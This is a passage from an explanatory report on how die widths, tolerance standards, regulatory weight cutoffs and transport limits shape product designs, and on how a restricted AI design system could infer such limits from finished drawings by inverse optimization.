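On these figures, only Protolabs would accept the 10 mm lip. The differences for aluminum and mild steel may mean little, because companies don't necessarily measure a flange from the same point. A difference of one sheet thickness would account for most of the gap in those two materials, but it can't account for the gap in stainless steel, where SendCutSend's minimum is more than 6 mm longer than either of the others.

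SendCutSend bends 2.5 mm aluminum over a 16 mm die and stainless steel of the same thickness over a 25 mm die. The 0.71*W* formula gives minimums of 11.3 and 17.7 mm for these dies, close to the published 11.8 and 18.6 mm. The company may have chosen the wider die for physical reasons, because stainless steel is harder to bend and a wide die needs less force, but the specific 25 mm width still depends on the dies it owns.

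The effect of the die is even clearer within a single metal. SendCutSend's minimum flange length for mild steel is 11.8 mm in 0.119-inch sheet and 18.8 mm in 0.135-inch sheet. The steel is 13% thicker, but the flange has to be 59% longer because the company switches from the 16 mm die to the 25 mm die between these two thicknesses, not because any property of the steel changes abruptly.

Shops accept such jumps so they can own fewer dies. The machine maker Bystronic says a shop can bend everything from 0.030 to 0.250 inches thick with four die openings, each twice as wide as the one before. SendCutSend's table also lists four openings, at 0.472, 0.630, 0.984 and 1.575 inches. These equal 12, 16, 25 and 40 mm, so the tools are evidently metric even though the catalog uses inches.

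A designer who doesn't know which shop will get the order can make the lip longer. A 12 mm lip would satisfy all three companies and add 0.8 grams of aluminum to the bracket. A stainless steel lip would have to be almost 19 mm long. The shop-specific rule starts to limit the design when there is no room for the extra length, for example because a pipe runs 11 mm above the flange. The designer then has to find a shop with a narrow die or a folding machine, or leave out the lip.

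General rules of thumb are not a safe substitute for shop-specific rules. The Fabricator's *What happens when you don't design for the press brake* gives a minimum lip length, under perfect conditions, of twice the thickness plus the inside radius, or 7.5 mm for the bracket. Xometry's quick-reference table gives a minimum of four times the thickness, which would allow the 10 mm lip, but the more detailed table on the same page lists a minimum of 12 mm.

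### How long to cut the flat sheet

The shop also has to know how much sheet each bend uses up. Ballegeer and Benoit use the standard formula for this length, the bend allowance:

BA = (π/180)·*θ*·(*r* + *K*·*t*)

Here *θ* is the bend angle in degrees, and *K* is the distance from the inner face to the layer that neither stretches nor shrinks, as a fraction of the sheet's thickness. The formula gives the length of the arc along that layer. For a 90° bend with *r* = *t* = 2.5 mm, this is 5.11 mm if *K* is 0.3 and 5.89 mm if *K* is 0.5. An error in *K* could therefore make the bracket wrong by up to 0.8 mm at each bend.

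Ballegeer and Benoit call *K* a material-specific factor that typically lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Fabricators' tables suggest that it also depends on the shop's methods. For the aluminum alloy 5082 bent to a radius no larger than its thickness, Xometry recommends 0.36 if the punch pushes the sheet only partway into the die and 0.44 if it presses the sheet to the bottom. The allowance would then be 5.34 or 5.65 mm, a difference of 0.31 mm, which is larger than the 0.25 mm error in flange height that Xometry's guidelines allow.

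The designer can usually leave *K* to the shop. Davis notes that fabricators adjust the flat pattern to suit their tools and material, and that for most projects the designer only needs to check that the part unfolds. Given a drawing of the finished bracket with its folded dimensions and tolerances, the shop can work out the flat pattern using its own *K*. A customer who draws the flat pattern needs the shop's value, which is why SendCutSend publishes its values and a calculator. A restricted design system could therefore do without the shop's *K* if it always described the finished part.

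### Tolerance grades and what workshops achieved

No workshop makes a part to the exact size on the drawing, so the designer also states a tolerance. Half a millimeter either way may be enough for the bracket, but the pump's shaft has to fit its bearing much more closely. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2010) provides standard tolerance grades for such fits, and attributes the need for them to mass production with interchangeable parts and to the "inherent inaccuracy of manufacturing methods".

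The formula behind the grades appears in the previous edition, ISO 286-1 of 1988, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *ISO System of Limits and Fits* (1993). For sizes up to 500 mm it defines a tolerance unit *i*, in micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter):

*i* = 0.45·*D*^(1/3) + 0.001·*D*

Because of the cube root, a shaft eight times as thick gets only about twice the tolerance. *D* is the geometric mean of the two ends of the size range that includes the shaft's diameter. A 25 mm shaft falls in the range from 18 to 30 mm, so *D* is √(18 × 30) ≈ 23.2 mm and *i* is about 1.31 µm. The tolerance for IT7, a fairly fine grade, is 16*i*, or 20.9 µm, which the standard rounds to 21 µm. If the designer sets the upper limit at 25 mm, the shaft may measure anything from 24.979 to 25.000 mm.

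A committee fitted the formula, rather loosely, to what workshops were doing. The standard traces the system to an earlier one by ISO's predecessor, the ISA, which was "mainly based on practical experience in industry". According to Schlesinger (1938), fourteen European countries adopted the ISA system in December 1936, for products ranging from the finest roller bearings to rough farm machines. The standard describes the formula as empirically derived, combining various national practices with the premise that, for any one process, errors grow with size along a roughly parabolic curve. It also acknowledges that the system has no coherent mathematical base, and that some published values depart from the formula to give more even steps.

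*Suggestions on the Determination of the Safety Zone* (Lechner, 1958) interprets the cube-root term as variation in manufacturing and the linear term as an allowance for measurement errors. At 25 mm, the linear term contributes only about 2% of the unit. The paper also cites workshop data in which variation followed a cube root for sizes below 2,000 mm, once a constant had been added for the measuring method. These data support the shape of the curve well beyond the range for which the committee had used it.

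Workshop practice determined how the tolerance grows with size, but the spacing of the grades comes from a numbering convention, much like the sizes of stock parts. From IT6 upward, the multipliers are 10, 16 (for IT7), 25, 40, 64 and 100, nearly the same as the R5 series of preferred numbers. According to Engineers Edge, the current standard no longer includes the formula, so a designer who consults the current edition sees only the resulting numbers.

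None of this shows whether a given shop can hold 21 µm. *Design, Specification and Tolerancing of Micrometer-Tolerance Assemblies* (Swyt, 1995) matches grades to typical processes. For example, a tolerance of ±10 µm on a 100 mm part corresponds to IT6 and calls for grinding or fine honing. The paper also reports that tolerances on manufactured goods had been tightening about tenfold every twenty years. Workshops got better at meeting the same grades.

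### Material supply and scrap

An engineer could argue that even the minimum bend radius holds only for a known supply of metal and an acceptable amount of scrap. It looked like a process limit because a different die can't make an alloy more ductile, but Davis notes that cracking also depends on the tools and the grain direction. Xometry advises shops to place the bend line across the grain. A radius that works in one layout may therefore crack the sheet in another. Material also varies between deliveries, and at a tight radius some pieces will crack while others hold.

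Suppose 5% of brackets crack at a radius of 2.5 mm and 30% at 1.5 mm. If a shop scraps a share *s* of its parts, each good part costs 1/(1 − *s*) times as much as it would without scrap, which is 5% more at the larger radius and 43% more at the smaller one. A customer who needs one very compact prototype might accept the smaller radius, but a manufacturer ordering ten thousand brackets almost certainly wouldn't. A published minimum radius therefore includes someone's judgment about what share of cracked parts is acceptable.

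Swyt describes a car-engine plant that sorted holes by size to meet a tolerance its boring process could not hold. The plant bored holes of about 20 mm for the pins that connect pistons to their rods, and the holes varied over a range of 12 µm, which was too much for a good fit. Rather than scrap most of the parts, the plant measured every hole, sorted the holes into four size classes and matched each one with a pin made for its class. Two years earlier it had needed seven classes, and it planned to buy new boring technology that would make sorting unnecessary.

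Some limits also disappear when a shop changes the process, so a process limit is meaningful only if the process is named precisely. In The Fabricator's *Design tips for sheet metal*, a job-shop owner explains that punched holes generally have to be at least as wide as the sheet is thick, since a thinner punch would bend or break. That limit applies to any shop with similar punches, but the owner's shop cuts smaller holes with a laser. Similarly, a part whose flat pattern overlaps can be cut as two pieces and welded, much as Davis suggests for a U that is too narrow for the press brake.

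Few published limits are purely physical, as the objection says, but many combine a general relation with a number that the shop supplies, so physical and institutional knowledge can still be separated in those rules. The minimum flange is 0.71*W* in any shop with a V-shaped die, where the die width *W* depends on which dies the shop owns. The stretch in a bend is *t*/(2*r* + *t*) everywhere, but the scrap rate a shop accepts is a business decision. A restricted design system could learn the relations in training and receive a few numbers with each order, such as a die width of 16 mm, without being told which shop owns the die.

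This works less well when the number comes from trial and error. SendCutSend bends 0.080-inch and 0.090-inch sheets of the same aluminum alloy over the same die, to nearly the same radius, but its value of *K* is 0.48 for the thinner sheet and 0.37 for the thicker one. The bend allowance formula doesn't account for this drop. It may come from the metal, the punch or the way the company measured its test bends, and an outsider with only the table can't tell which.

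## Regulatory categories and transport limits in product dimensions

A factory that can make a 249 g drone can make a 290 g one just as easily, but the lighter drone may need fewer permits. The designer therefore has a reason to save 41 g that has nothing to do with the factory's machines. Limits like this apply once a product is finished, when somebody has to deliver, certify or sell it. They are often cutoffs, and the product needs permission or costs more on only one side.

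### How a cutoff moves a design

Suppose a company's best drone would weigh *m*₀ if there were no rules, and that a drone of any other mass *m* loses the company *k*(*m*₀ − *m*)² in performance or production cost. A rule then adds a cost *P* to every drone that weighs *L* or more, perhaps because some buyers won't take an exam to fly it. If *m*₀ is above *L*, the company can keep its preferred drone and bear the cost *P*, or shrink the drone to just below *L* and lose *k*(*m*₀ − *L*)². Shrinking is cheaper if

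*m*₀ − *L* < √(*P*/*k*).

With a cutoff of 250 g, a cost of $50 per drone and a *k* of $0.02 per gram squared, the right-hand side is 50 g. A company that would have built a 280 g drone reduces it to just under 250 g, but leaves a 320 g drone unchanged. Designs therefore cluster just below the cutoff, with a gap above it. If the rule bans heavier drones, companies must shrink or abandon every design over the cutoff. If a rule favors heavy products, designs cluster at the cutoff or just above it.

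### Drones just under 250 grams

A drone in C0, the lightest class in European Union law, must have a maximum take-off mass below 250 g including payload, according to the *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. In most member states, people can fly a C0 drone without a pilot's license.

DJI lists its Mini 4 Pro drone at under 249 g, with a 77.9 g battery and a flight time of 34 minutes. A 121 g battery extends the flight to 45 minutes but brings the drone to roughly 290 g. DJI lists the newer Mini 5 Pro at 249.9 g with a flight time of 36 minutes, or about 296 g and 52 minutes with a larger battery. DJI doesn't sell either of the larger batteries in Europe.

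These pairs come close to a direct comparison between designs with and without the rule. The heavier battery gives the Mini 5 Pro 44% more flight time for 18% more mass, so many buyers would probably prefer a drone well above 250 g if the law treated both versions alike. The best mass without the rule is harder to estimate, because the heavier battery also lowers the maximum take-off altitude and a designer free of the cutoff might choose a different frame and motors.

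Someone who saw only the Mini 4 Pro would have little reason to suspect a legal limit on its weight. The newer model has a larger camera sensor and adds a forward-facing laser scanner, but its standard battery is nearly 7 g lighter, and the total weight has stayed just below 250 g. A reader comparing the two could guess that some limit keeps the weight there, but not whether it comes from aviation law or a postal rate.

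Some rules don't affect a product's shape, so a drawing of its exterior won't show their effects. DJI lists the Mini 4 Pro's radio at up to 33 dBm (2 watts) in the 2.4 GHz band under US rules, but only up to 20 dBm (0.1 watts) under European ones. The listed maximum range is 20 km under US rules and 10 km under European ones.

DroneXL (2025) reports that many Mini 5 Pros weigh 252 or 253 g, just over the cutoff, and still count as C0. According to an EASA engineer, the technical standard allows a 3% deviation from the declared mass, so the effective limit for this drone is about 257 g. The allowance doesn't cover home-built drones. T3's *DJI Mini 5 Pro review* adds that British and American authorities don't automatically accept the declared 249.9 g, so the same drone can be within the limit in one country and over it in another.

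### Where the 250 grams came from

An American committee reached the same figure by calculation. The FAA's UAS Registration Task Force, in its *RTF ARC Recommendations Final Report* (2015), advised the Federal Aviation Administration on which drones their owners should have to register. It started from an estimate that an object with 80 joules of kinetic energy has a 30% chance of killing a person it hits on the head. A falling drone stops accelerating when air resistance equals its weight:

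*mg* = ½*ρSC*ᵈ*V*²

Here *ρ* is the density of air, *S* the area the drone presents to the air, *C*ᵈ its drag coefficient and *V* its speed. The kinetic energy ½*mV*² is then *m*²*g*/(*ρSC*ᵈ). With the task force's values of 1.225 kg/m³, 0.02 m² and 0.3, a drone reaches 80 joules at a mass of about 245 g, which the task force gave as 250 g. With twice the drag coefficient, the mass would have been about 346 g.

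The task force then estimated that such a drone would cause less than one death on the ground per 20 million flight hours. This assumed one failure every 100 hours over a densely populated city, with a fifth of the people outdoors. Some members thought the 250 g threshold was too strict because it would cover toys, and others wanted no exemption. They agreed that the threshold was for registration only, and that the FAA should not base flying restrictions on it unless safety concerns required that. European law now uses the same threshold to set flying permissions.

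### Japanese cars at the weight steps

In Japan, cars just above a weight cutoff have the advantage of a lower fuel-economy target, because the government sets targets that fall in steps as cars get heavier. Until new rules arrived in 2009, the target was 13 km per liter for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 km per liter for one at 1,520 kg. Each company had to meet the average target for the cars it sold, so it could gain by making a car slightly heavier.

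*The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2014) measures the response using government data on all new car models sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013, between about 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. It counts the versions in each 10 kg band of weight and fits a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the bands at the thresholds. The curve estimates how many versions would be in each band if no company were aiming for a threshold. Any excess above the curve at a threshold consists of cars that gained weight to reach it.

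Ito and Sallee assumed that those cars had each moved up by no more than one step. They therefore raised the curve over the step just below each threshold until it accounted for all the cars, and repeated the calculation until the result settled. If some cars moved further, the true weight gains are larger than their estimates.

At 1,520 kg they found 3.75 times as many versions as the curve predicts, an excess of 285, with an average gain of 115 kg. About 73% of the versions at that weight would therefore have been lighter without the step. Across the market, about 10% of versions had gained weight, by 110 kg on average.

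The 2009 rule change is even better evidence. The new steps were narrower and most began at different weights, and the piles moved with them, for example from 1,520 kg to 1,540 kg. It is hard to see how mechanics or buyers' tastes could have produced the same shift.

The comparison is with an equally strict single target for all cars, not with a market that has no fuel rules. A single target could lead companies to make cars lighter, so the weight they would choose without any rule remains unknown.

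Nobody could tell from one 1,520 kg car whether its maker had added weight to reach the step. Someone with the weights of thousands of cars could find the steps without knowing about the fuel economy targets (a later section covers the general method for inferring limits from data). But this works only because the targets fall in steps. In the United States, since 2012, the fuel economy target has been set to fall smoothly as a car's footprint, the area of the rectangle between its tires, increases. Companies there also have a reason to make cars larger, but the cars would not cluster at any particular size.

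### Turbine towers that fit under bridges

A wind-turbine tower is a tapering steel tube, and a wide tube needs less steel than a narrow one for the same bending stiffness. For a thin-walled tube of diameter *D* and wall thickness *t*, the steel per meter of height is proportional to *Dt* and the bending stiffness to *D*³*t*. Halving the diameter at the same stiffness therefore requires a wall eight times as thick and four times as much steel.

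Trucks have to carry the tower sections to the site. Reuters Events' *US turbine tower group tests on-site welding to hit 180 m* gives 4.3 m as the largest diameter they can carry. It also quotes Owen Roberts, an engineer at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, who called towers "highly under-optimized" because of a 5.2 m bridge limit. The difference presumably leaves room for the trailer and some clearance. The limit varies with the route and is sometimes 4.6 m, according to Reuters Events' *Rising wind turbine sizes spur new hoisting, design solutions*.

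Roberts also worked on *Analysis of Ideal Towers for Tall Wind Applications* (Dykes, Damiani and colleagues, 2018), which calculated how the limit affects tower mass. The study used an optimizer to find the lightest tower for a 3.3 MW turbine with a base at most 4.3 m wide, at most 6.2 m wide, or of any width. The table gives the results in metric tons for flexible towers, which rely on the turbine's control system to avoid damaging vibration.

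| Height of rotor hub | Base up to 4.3 m | Base up to 6.2 m | No limit on base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 180 | 130 | 120 |
| 120 m | 440 | 300 | 280 |
| 160 m | 880 | 560 | 470 |

The effect is larger for traditional towers, which avoid vibration by being stiff. At 120 m, such a tower weighs 900 tons with the road limit and 290 without it, and the unrestricted version has a base nearly 10 m wide.

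Two towers on the market that trucks can carry, at 120 and 140 m, weigh much less than the model predicted, probably because their turbines differ from the one in the study and have controls that reduce the load on the tower. The same controls would also make a wide tower lighter, so the road limit would still require extra steel. However, the lightest tower isn't necessarily the cheapest, because the optimizer left out the cost of bringing a factory's equipment to the site.

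An engineer could learn more from one tower than from one car or drone. Given the loads, the engineer could calculate that a wider base would save steel and conclude that something other than mechanics had limited the base to 4.3 m. The cause could be a low bridge on the delivery route or a factory rolling machine that could not make a wider tube, and the tower would look the same in either case.

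### Whether permission is part of manufacturability

DJI's larger batteries show that its factories can make a drone of nearly 300 g, though it would not be a C0 drone. A Japanese carmaker can likewise build a car that misses its fuel target, and can sell it if other models make up the shortfall. Premise 1 of the earlier argument concerned rules that determine whether a design can be made. The rules here mostly affect whether the finished product can reach a customer, so they give that premise little support.

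A factory might be able to weld a 10 m tower base, but the tower can't be built if the base can't be delivered to the wind farm. Dykes and colleagues treat manufacturing and transport as separate constraints. Their manufacturability constraint is a ratio of diameter to wall thickness that keeps the steel weldable, and their transportability constraint is the 4.3 m road limit.

A company that wants a drone for the European market has good reason to put the class limits in the order, alongside the camera and the flight time, because a drone it can't certify is as useless to it as one it can't make. The limits are still not facts about manufacturing. Some regulations do affect manufacturing directly, such as a ban on a solvent that a shop uses to clean its parts.

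### Giving the system only the number

A developer could describe the European class in the order without mentioning a regulator. The order would have to specify a mass below 250 g including payload, a maximum speed of 19 m/s and a maximum height of 120 m. It could include the 3% tolerance as an allowance for variation in production. A restricted design system could meet all these limits without any information about EASA.

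When a rule imposes a cost instead of a ban, the system needs more information than a limit. For a Japanese car, it would need the whole table of weight steps and a figure for what each extra kilometer per liter is worth to the company, which depends on the other cars the company sells. American drone tariffs depend on weight, features and country of origin. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's drone tariffs hit 100%, Europe capped at 15%*, reports rates of 100% on drones over 25 kg and on models with thermal imaging, with caps of 15% for the EU and 10% for the UK. Someone outside the system could still convert these rates into extra costs for a thermal camera at "site A" or "site B", without naming a country.

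The wording of the limit matters most for the tower. A system told to keep the base diameter below 4.3 m will thicken the walls rather than widen the base. If it is instead told that every piece must pass through a 4.3 m opening on its way to the site, it can look for ways to assemble a wide tower from smaller pieces. The company Keystone does this by welding towers on site. Neither instruction mentions roads or bridges, but writing the second requires knowing why the limit exists.

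### When the rule changes

A number learned without the reason for it can go out of date unnoticed. Suppose a system learned from older Japanese cars to turn a 1,405 kg design into a 1,520 kg one. Under the rules introduced in 2009, the car would reach the same lower target at 1,430 kg, so 90 kg of the added weight would have no regulatory benefit. A developer could avoid this error by keeping the table of weight steps up to date, but the error would be harder to correct in a system that had learned the old steps from finished designs.

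A weight limit can stay in force while the benefit of meeting it shrinks. On January 1, 2026, the United Kingdom lowered the weight at which drone users must take a theory test from 250 g to 100 g. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA)'s *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* estimates that this could affect up to 500,000 people. Drones under 250 g may still fly over people, but so may heavier drones in class UK1, according to the CAA's *Getting what you need to fly legally*. A system with a fixed 250 g limit would keep giving up 16 minutes of flight time, even though British customers now get much less in return.

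Knowing the reason for the 250 g limit would also help if regulators replaced the limit with a different measure. A 300 g drone with 50% more drag area than the task force assumed would hit the ground with about the same energy as the task force's 250 g drone. The extra drag area doesn't help it meet a mass limit, which the task force preferred partly because owners could easily understand it. The drone would pass under an energy limit, and a system that understood the original calculation could design it immediately.

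Designers who know a rule's purpose may still not serve it. Japanese carmakers presumably knew that the targets were meant to save fuel, but they still added weight, which makes cars use more fuel. Ito and Sallee put the cost of the resulting extra traffic deaths at about $1 billion a year. A system with only the table of steps could find the same trick, but it would lack the information to warn an engineer that the extra weight defeats the rule's purpose.

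Predicting regulatory changes takes knowledge of institutions that a restricted design system would lack. Fred (2026), in *Réglementation européenne*, an article on the French drone site Helicomicro, reports proposals for new European requirements on drones over 100 g. Whether the EU adopts them depends on agencies, manufacturers and governments. A company planning a drone for 2028 could leave that forecast to its own staff and ask the system for two designs, one under 100 g and one under 250 g.

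## What a model can infer about suppliers from finished designs

An engineer could tell that something other than mechanics had narrowed the turbine tower's base, and the general form of that reasoning is called inverse optimization. Ordinary optimization starts from a goal and some limits and finds the best design. As Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021) explain in *Inverse Optimization*, the inverse method starts from decisions already made and looks for a goal or a set of limits under which they would have been the best available.

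Even if a developer deleted every supplier catalog and table of bending limits, a restricted design system would still learn from drawings, which record decisions based on that information.

### Reading a limit from a pile-up

In the forward problem, a designer chooses *x* to minimize a cost *f*(*x*) while satisfying limits of the form *g*ⱼ(*x*, *θ*) ≤ 0. Here *θ* stands for the numbers in the limits, such as a minimum flange length. In the inverse problem, a learner sees the finished design *x̂* and looks for values of *θ* that make it optimal. For smooth, convex problems (roughly, those with a single valley), a design that satisfies the limits is optimal if there are multipliers *λ*ⱼ ≥ 0 such that

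∇*f*(*x̂*) + Σ *λ*ⱼ∇*g*ⱼ(*x̂*, *θ*) = 0, and *λ*ⱼ*g*ⱼ(*x̂*, *θ*) = 0 for every *j*.

The first equation means that any small change that would lower the cost would also break a limit. The second means that either the design sits exactly on a limit, which makes that limit an active constraint, or the limit's multiplier is zero. A limit with a zero multiplier drops out of the first equation, so all a model can infer about it from the finished design is that the design satisfied it.

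Suppose a designer's ideal flange length is *a*, the penalty for choosing length *x* is (*x* − *a*)², and the shop's die requires *x* ≥ *L*. The designer draws *a* if it is at least *L*, and otherwise draws *L*. In the second case, the multiplier is 2(*L* − *a*), the rate at which the penalty would fall if the shop lowered its minimum.

Now suppose that *L* is 10 mm and that the ideal lengths are spread evenly from 5 to 25 mm. A quarter of them are below 10 mm, and designers have to lengthen these to exactly 10 mm. In an archive of 200 parts, about 50 flanges would be exactly 10 mm long, none would be shorter, and each millimeter above 10 would contain only about ten. A learner with no knowledge of dies could infer the limit from this cluster at 10 mm. Even an archive of 20 parts has about a 98% chance of containing at least two flanges of exactly that length.

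If every designer wanted flanges of at least 12 mm, the same die would not affect the archive. The model could infer only that the minimum flange length, if there is one, is no greater than the shortest flange in the archive.

Bolt holes cluster at every catalog size, so a model can also infer the list of sizes. Bossard's table has 20 coarse-thread diameters. If designers used them all equally often, it would take about 72 bolts, on average, for every diameter to appear. If half the bolts were M6 and the other sizes shared the rest equally, it would take about 135. A size that few shops stock, such as M7, might take thousands of bolts to appear. Its rarity is still useful information, because a designer who wants a bolt that is easy to buy should avoid that size.

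### When the designer's goal is unknown

A model can infer a supplier's limit from a single flange if it knows what the designer wanted. If it can calculate that the best flange for a certain pump is 7 mm long, and the drawing shows 10 mm, it has good reason to suspect that the supplier's limits affected the design. If it can't do that calculation, it can't rule out that the designer may simply have wanted 10 mm.

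Researchers face the same ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from sequences of actions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews methods that infer unstated limits instead. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), different combinations of goals and limits can explain the same behavior, so these methods generally assume that the goal is known and look for the smallest set of limits that fits. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that active constraints also widen the range of goals that could explain an expert's behavior. If a flange is at the 10 mm limit, for example, its ideal length could be 10 mm or anything shorter.

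More varied examples leave fewer possible explanations. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) points out that when the same decision-maker acts under several conditions, the right explanation has to fit every decision. If brackets for small, medium and large pumps all have 10 mm lips, a manufacturing limit is a more plausible explanation than three designers happening to want the same size.

A learner that can choose the constraints freely can make any observed solution to a linear problem optimal, as Chan and Kaw (2018) note in *Inverse optimization for the recovery of constraint parameters*. It could, for example, invent a separate limit for every flange. One of Chan and Kaw's methods therefore starts with a prior estimate of the constraints and changes it as little as possible, so the answer depends partly on that estimate.

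Chan and Kaw also consider decision-makers who leave a margin for uncertainty, whose choices look wasteful to anyone who ignores the margin. A designer who draws a 12 mm lip to suit all three of the fabricators compared earlier leaves such a margin. Lip lengths in these designers' drawings would cluster at 12 mm, even in the archive of a shop that can bend a 9.4 mm lip.

### Matching parts to suppliers

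Researchers at Georgia Tech have tried to infer what producers can make by examining parts they have already made. In *Process-aware Part Retrieval for Cyber Manufacturing using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues began with a network that finds similar parts. They took 1,354 computer models of bearings, gears, screws and other parts from FabWave, a public collection, and divided each shape into a grid of small cubes. The network learns to compress each part's shape and its material's density, strength and melting point into 32 numbers, and to reconstruct them from those numbers. The training data don't include how each part would be made.

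For each of 554 parts not used in training, the researchers then looked up the closest match among the 800 training parts. The match had the same function and the same main process (turning, milling or injection molding) in 93.0% of cases. The figure was 70.6% for a network given only shapes.

Part of that gap comes from how the researchers prepared the data. They gave each part a random material from those that McMaster-Carr, a supplier, lists for that type of part. They then assigned a manufacturing process by simple rules, one of which excluded injection molding for metal parts, so the material partly determined the correct answer.

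*A federated learning approach to automated and secure supplier selection*, by Yan, Wang and Puvvada, extends the method to choosing a supplier. Federated learning trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. A 2025 patent application for the method, *AI System and Method for Parts and Manufacturer Matching*, describes the steps. Each supplier trains a copy of the network on its own parts and sends only the resulting updates to a central server. The server combines the updates and returns an improved encoder, the half of the network that compresses part data. The suppliers keep the other half private so that nobody can use it to reconstruct their parts.

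When a customer submits a new part, the server compresses it into a set of numbers and sends them to every supplier. Each supplier measures the distance from the new part to its *k*th nearest neighbor in the supplier's own archive, where *k* is a fixed number. If that distance is less than the typical distance between parts already in the archive, the method counts the supplier as able to make the part.

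The researchers tested this on the FabWave parts with three invented suppliers. In the first test, one supplier had only turned parts, another only milled parts and the third only molded parts, so choosing a supplier only required recognizing the manufacturing process. The method chose the right supplier 89% of the time, compared with 90.6% for a conventional classifier trained in the same way.

In the second test, the suppliers' abilities overlapped. For example, two of them could turn parts, but one accepted only tolerances below 0.0254 mm and the other only tolerances of 0.0127 mm or more. The task was to identify every supplier that could make a part. The method's accuracy, averaged over the suppliers, was 87% according to the paper's abstract and 87.8% according to the patent application. The classifier's was 65.2%.

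The classifier did badly because the researchers labeled each training part with only one supplier, even when two could make it. They did this because a real supplier knows only what is in its own archive. But training counted the other supplier as a wrong answer, so the classifier treated parts a supplier had not made as parts it could not make.

The Georgia Tech method doesn't use process or supplier labels in its training objective, but it does require a record of whose archive each part is in, which serves as a label. If a developer merged the archives and removed the names, a model could learn the same similarities between parts but couldn't match each group to the supplier that made it. The researchers still needed the full list of capable suppliers for each part to measure accuracy.

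These results are weak evidence about real suppliers. The invented suppliers differed in their processes and tolerances, a much larger difference than that between a shop with a 16 mm die and one with a 25 mm die. Zhao's *Learning the Capabilities of Manufacturing Processes Using Data-driven Methods* also used synthetic training and test data.

### A rule's value and its source

The flange calculation includes the limit *L* but not its source. A 10 mm minimum could come from a die about 14 mm wide, a customer's drafting standard, or an inspector's gauge that doesn't fit shorter flanges. These causes would all lead to the same designs, so a model may learn the 10 mm limit without learning whose die caused it, or whether a die was involved at all. More drawings of the same kind would make the value more certain but wouldn't help identify its source.

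Drawings that cover several sheet thicknesses or dates can help show whether a limit comes from a supplier's dies or from a drafting standard. A limit caused by dies stays roughly constant over some thicknesses and then jumps, as SendCutSend's does when it switches to a wider die. Someone who knows the geometry of bending could divide each minimum by 0.71 to get a short list of die widths. A drafting standard would probably produce a different pattern. A limit that changes in every drawing at once suggests a new standard, while a change in a few drawings suggests that some shop bought a new tool.

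A learner may be able to estimate how much work is subject to each limit. Suppose half the parts go to a shop with a minimum flange length of 10 mm and half to one with a minimum of 12 mm, and ideal lengths are spread evenly over the same range at both. Then 12.5% of all flanges will be exactly 10 mm long and 17.5% exactly 12 mm. Lengths between the two will be half as common, per millimeter, as lengths above 12 mm, because only one shop can make them. The learner can recover both limits and the equal division of work from this pattern. But a single shop that owned two dies and used whichever was free would produce the same pattern.

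From a finished design's geometry, a model can infer that a limit exists, what its value is and sometimes how much work it affects. The model has to get a supplier's name or the reason for its purchases from another source, such as the company details in the corner of a drawing or text that a filter missed (a later section covers inference from filtered text). This is relevant to premise 3 of the earlier argument, which depends partly on whether a system can infer facts about institutions from their conventions.

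### Designs that never reach the archive

In the flange example, the archive still held corrected versions of the designs that the shop could not make. Often such designs are missing altogether, which causes survivorship bias, the distortion that arises when data include only the cases that passed some test. Ballegeer and Benoit had to simulate their parts for this reason. *Deep Learning based Manufacturing Capability Modeling for Process Planning Automation*, a Georgia Tech dissertation, proposes to infer what a process can do from data on "successfully produced parts".

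Suppose customers whose flanges are too short abandon their designs instead of lengthening the flanges. The archive then contains flanges spread evenly from 10 to 25 mm, with no pile-up at 10 mm. A learner can still estimate the minimum length, because the shortest of 100 such flanges will be about 10.15 mm long on average. But it can't determine whether the shop refused shorter flanges or nobody wanted them, because there is no longer a pile-up to show that some customers had wanted them.

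Missing records of failures can also make a shop look more capable than it is. If the shop in the earlier scrap example files only the drawings of brackets it delivered, the tight bend radius looks as successful as the wider one. A system trained on this archive might choose the tighter bend whenever space was short, with no sign that nearly a third of the parts would crack.

A model makes the opposite error when it treats an unfamiliar part as impossible to make. In *Machine Learning-Based Cyber Manufacturing Services*, Yan, Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system that represented each supplier by the parts it had successfully made. They point out that the system needed several comparable parts in the archive, and these may not exist. The federated method has a similar weakness, because its distance test would reject an unusual part that a supplier could easily make but no customer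 had ordered.

Rejected designs would help with all of these problems. If a shop accepted a 10.1 mm flange and rejected an otherwise identical one of 9.8 mm, the learner could locate the limit to within 0.3 mm. A note that the short leg had slipped into the die would also give the reason. But researchers have rarely used such examples in inverse optimization. *Expert-Guided Inverse Optimization for Convex Constraint Inference* (2022) reports finding no earlier work that inferred constraints from examples of decisions to avoid.

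### Preferences implicit in the state of the world

AI safety research uses a similar idea to help systems learn what people want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot whose owner, Alice, tells it to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot can infer that she has been avoiding it. The robot should therefore avoid it too.

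For each candidate set of preferences, their algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the ways Alice could have acted and left the room as it is. It then selects the set with the highest total. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) later treated the state of a room as one of many kinds of human choice from which a robot can learn.

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in small simulated worlds. It learned to avoid the vase, and in another world it learned to harvest apples after seeing two of them in a basket. It failed when the vase was far from any path Alice would have taken. She never had a reason to go near the vase, so its survival was no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked over it. The die presents the same problem when every designer wants at least 12 mm. The algorithm did avoid breaking the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it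 then had to consider more paths, some of which passed the vase.

One of the simulations also shows that a robot can act correctly even when the algorithm infers the wrong reason for a person's behavior. Alice has used one of two batteries to keep a toy train running. The algorithm concludes that she wants the train to run and also that she dislikes having batteries, because either preference would explain the missing battery. The robot still correctly delivers the other battery to the train. Similarly, a system can draw a 10 mm flange correctly even if it infers the wrong source for the limit.

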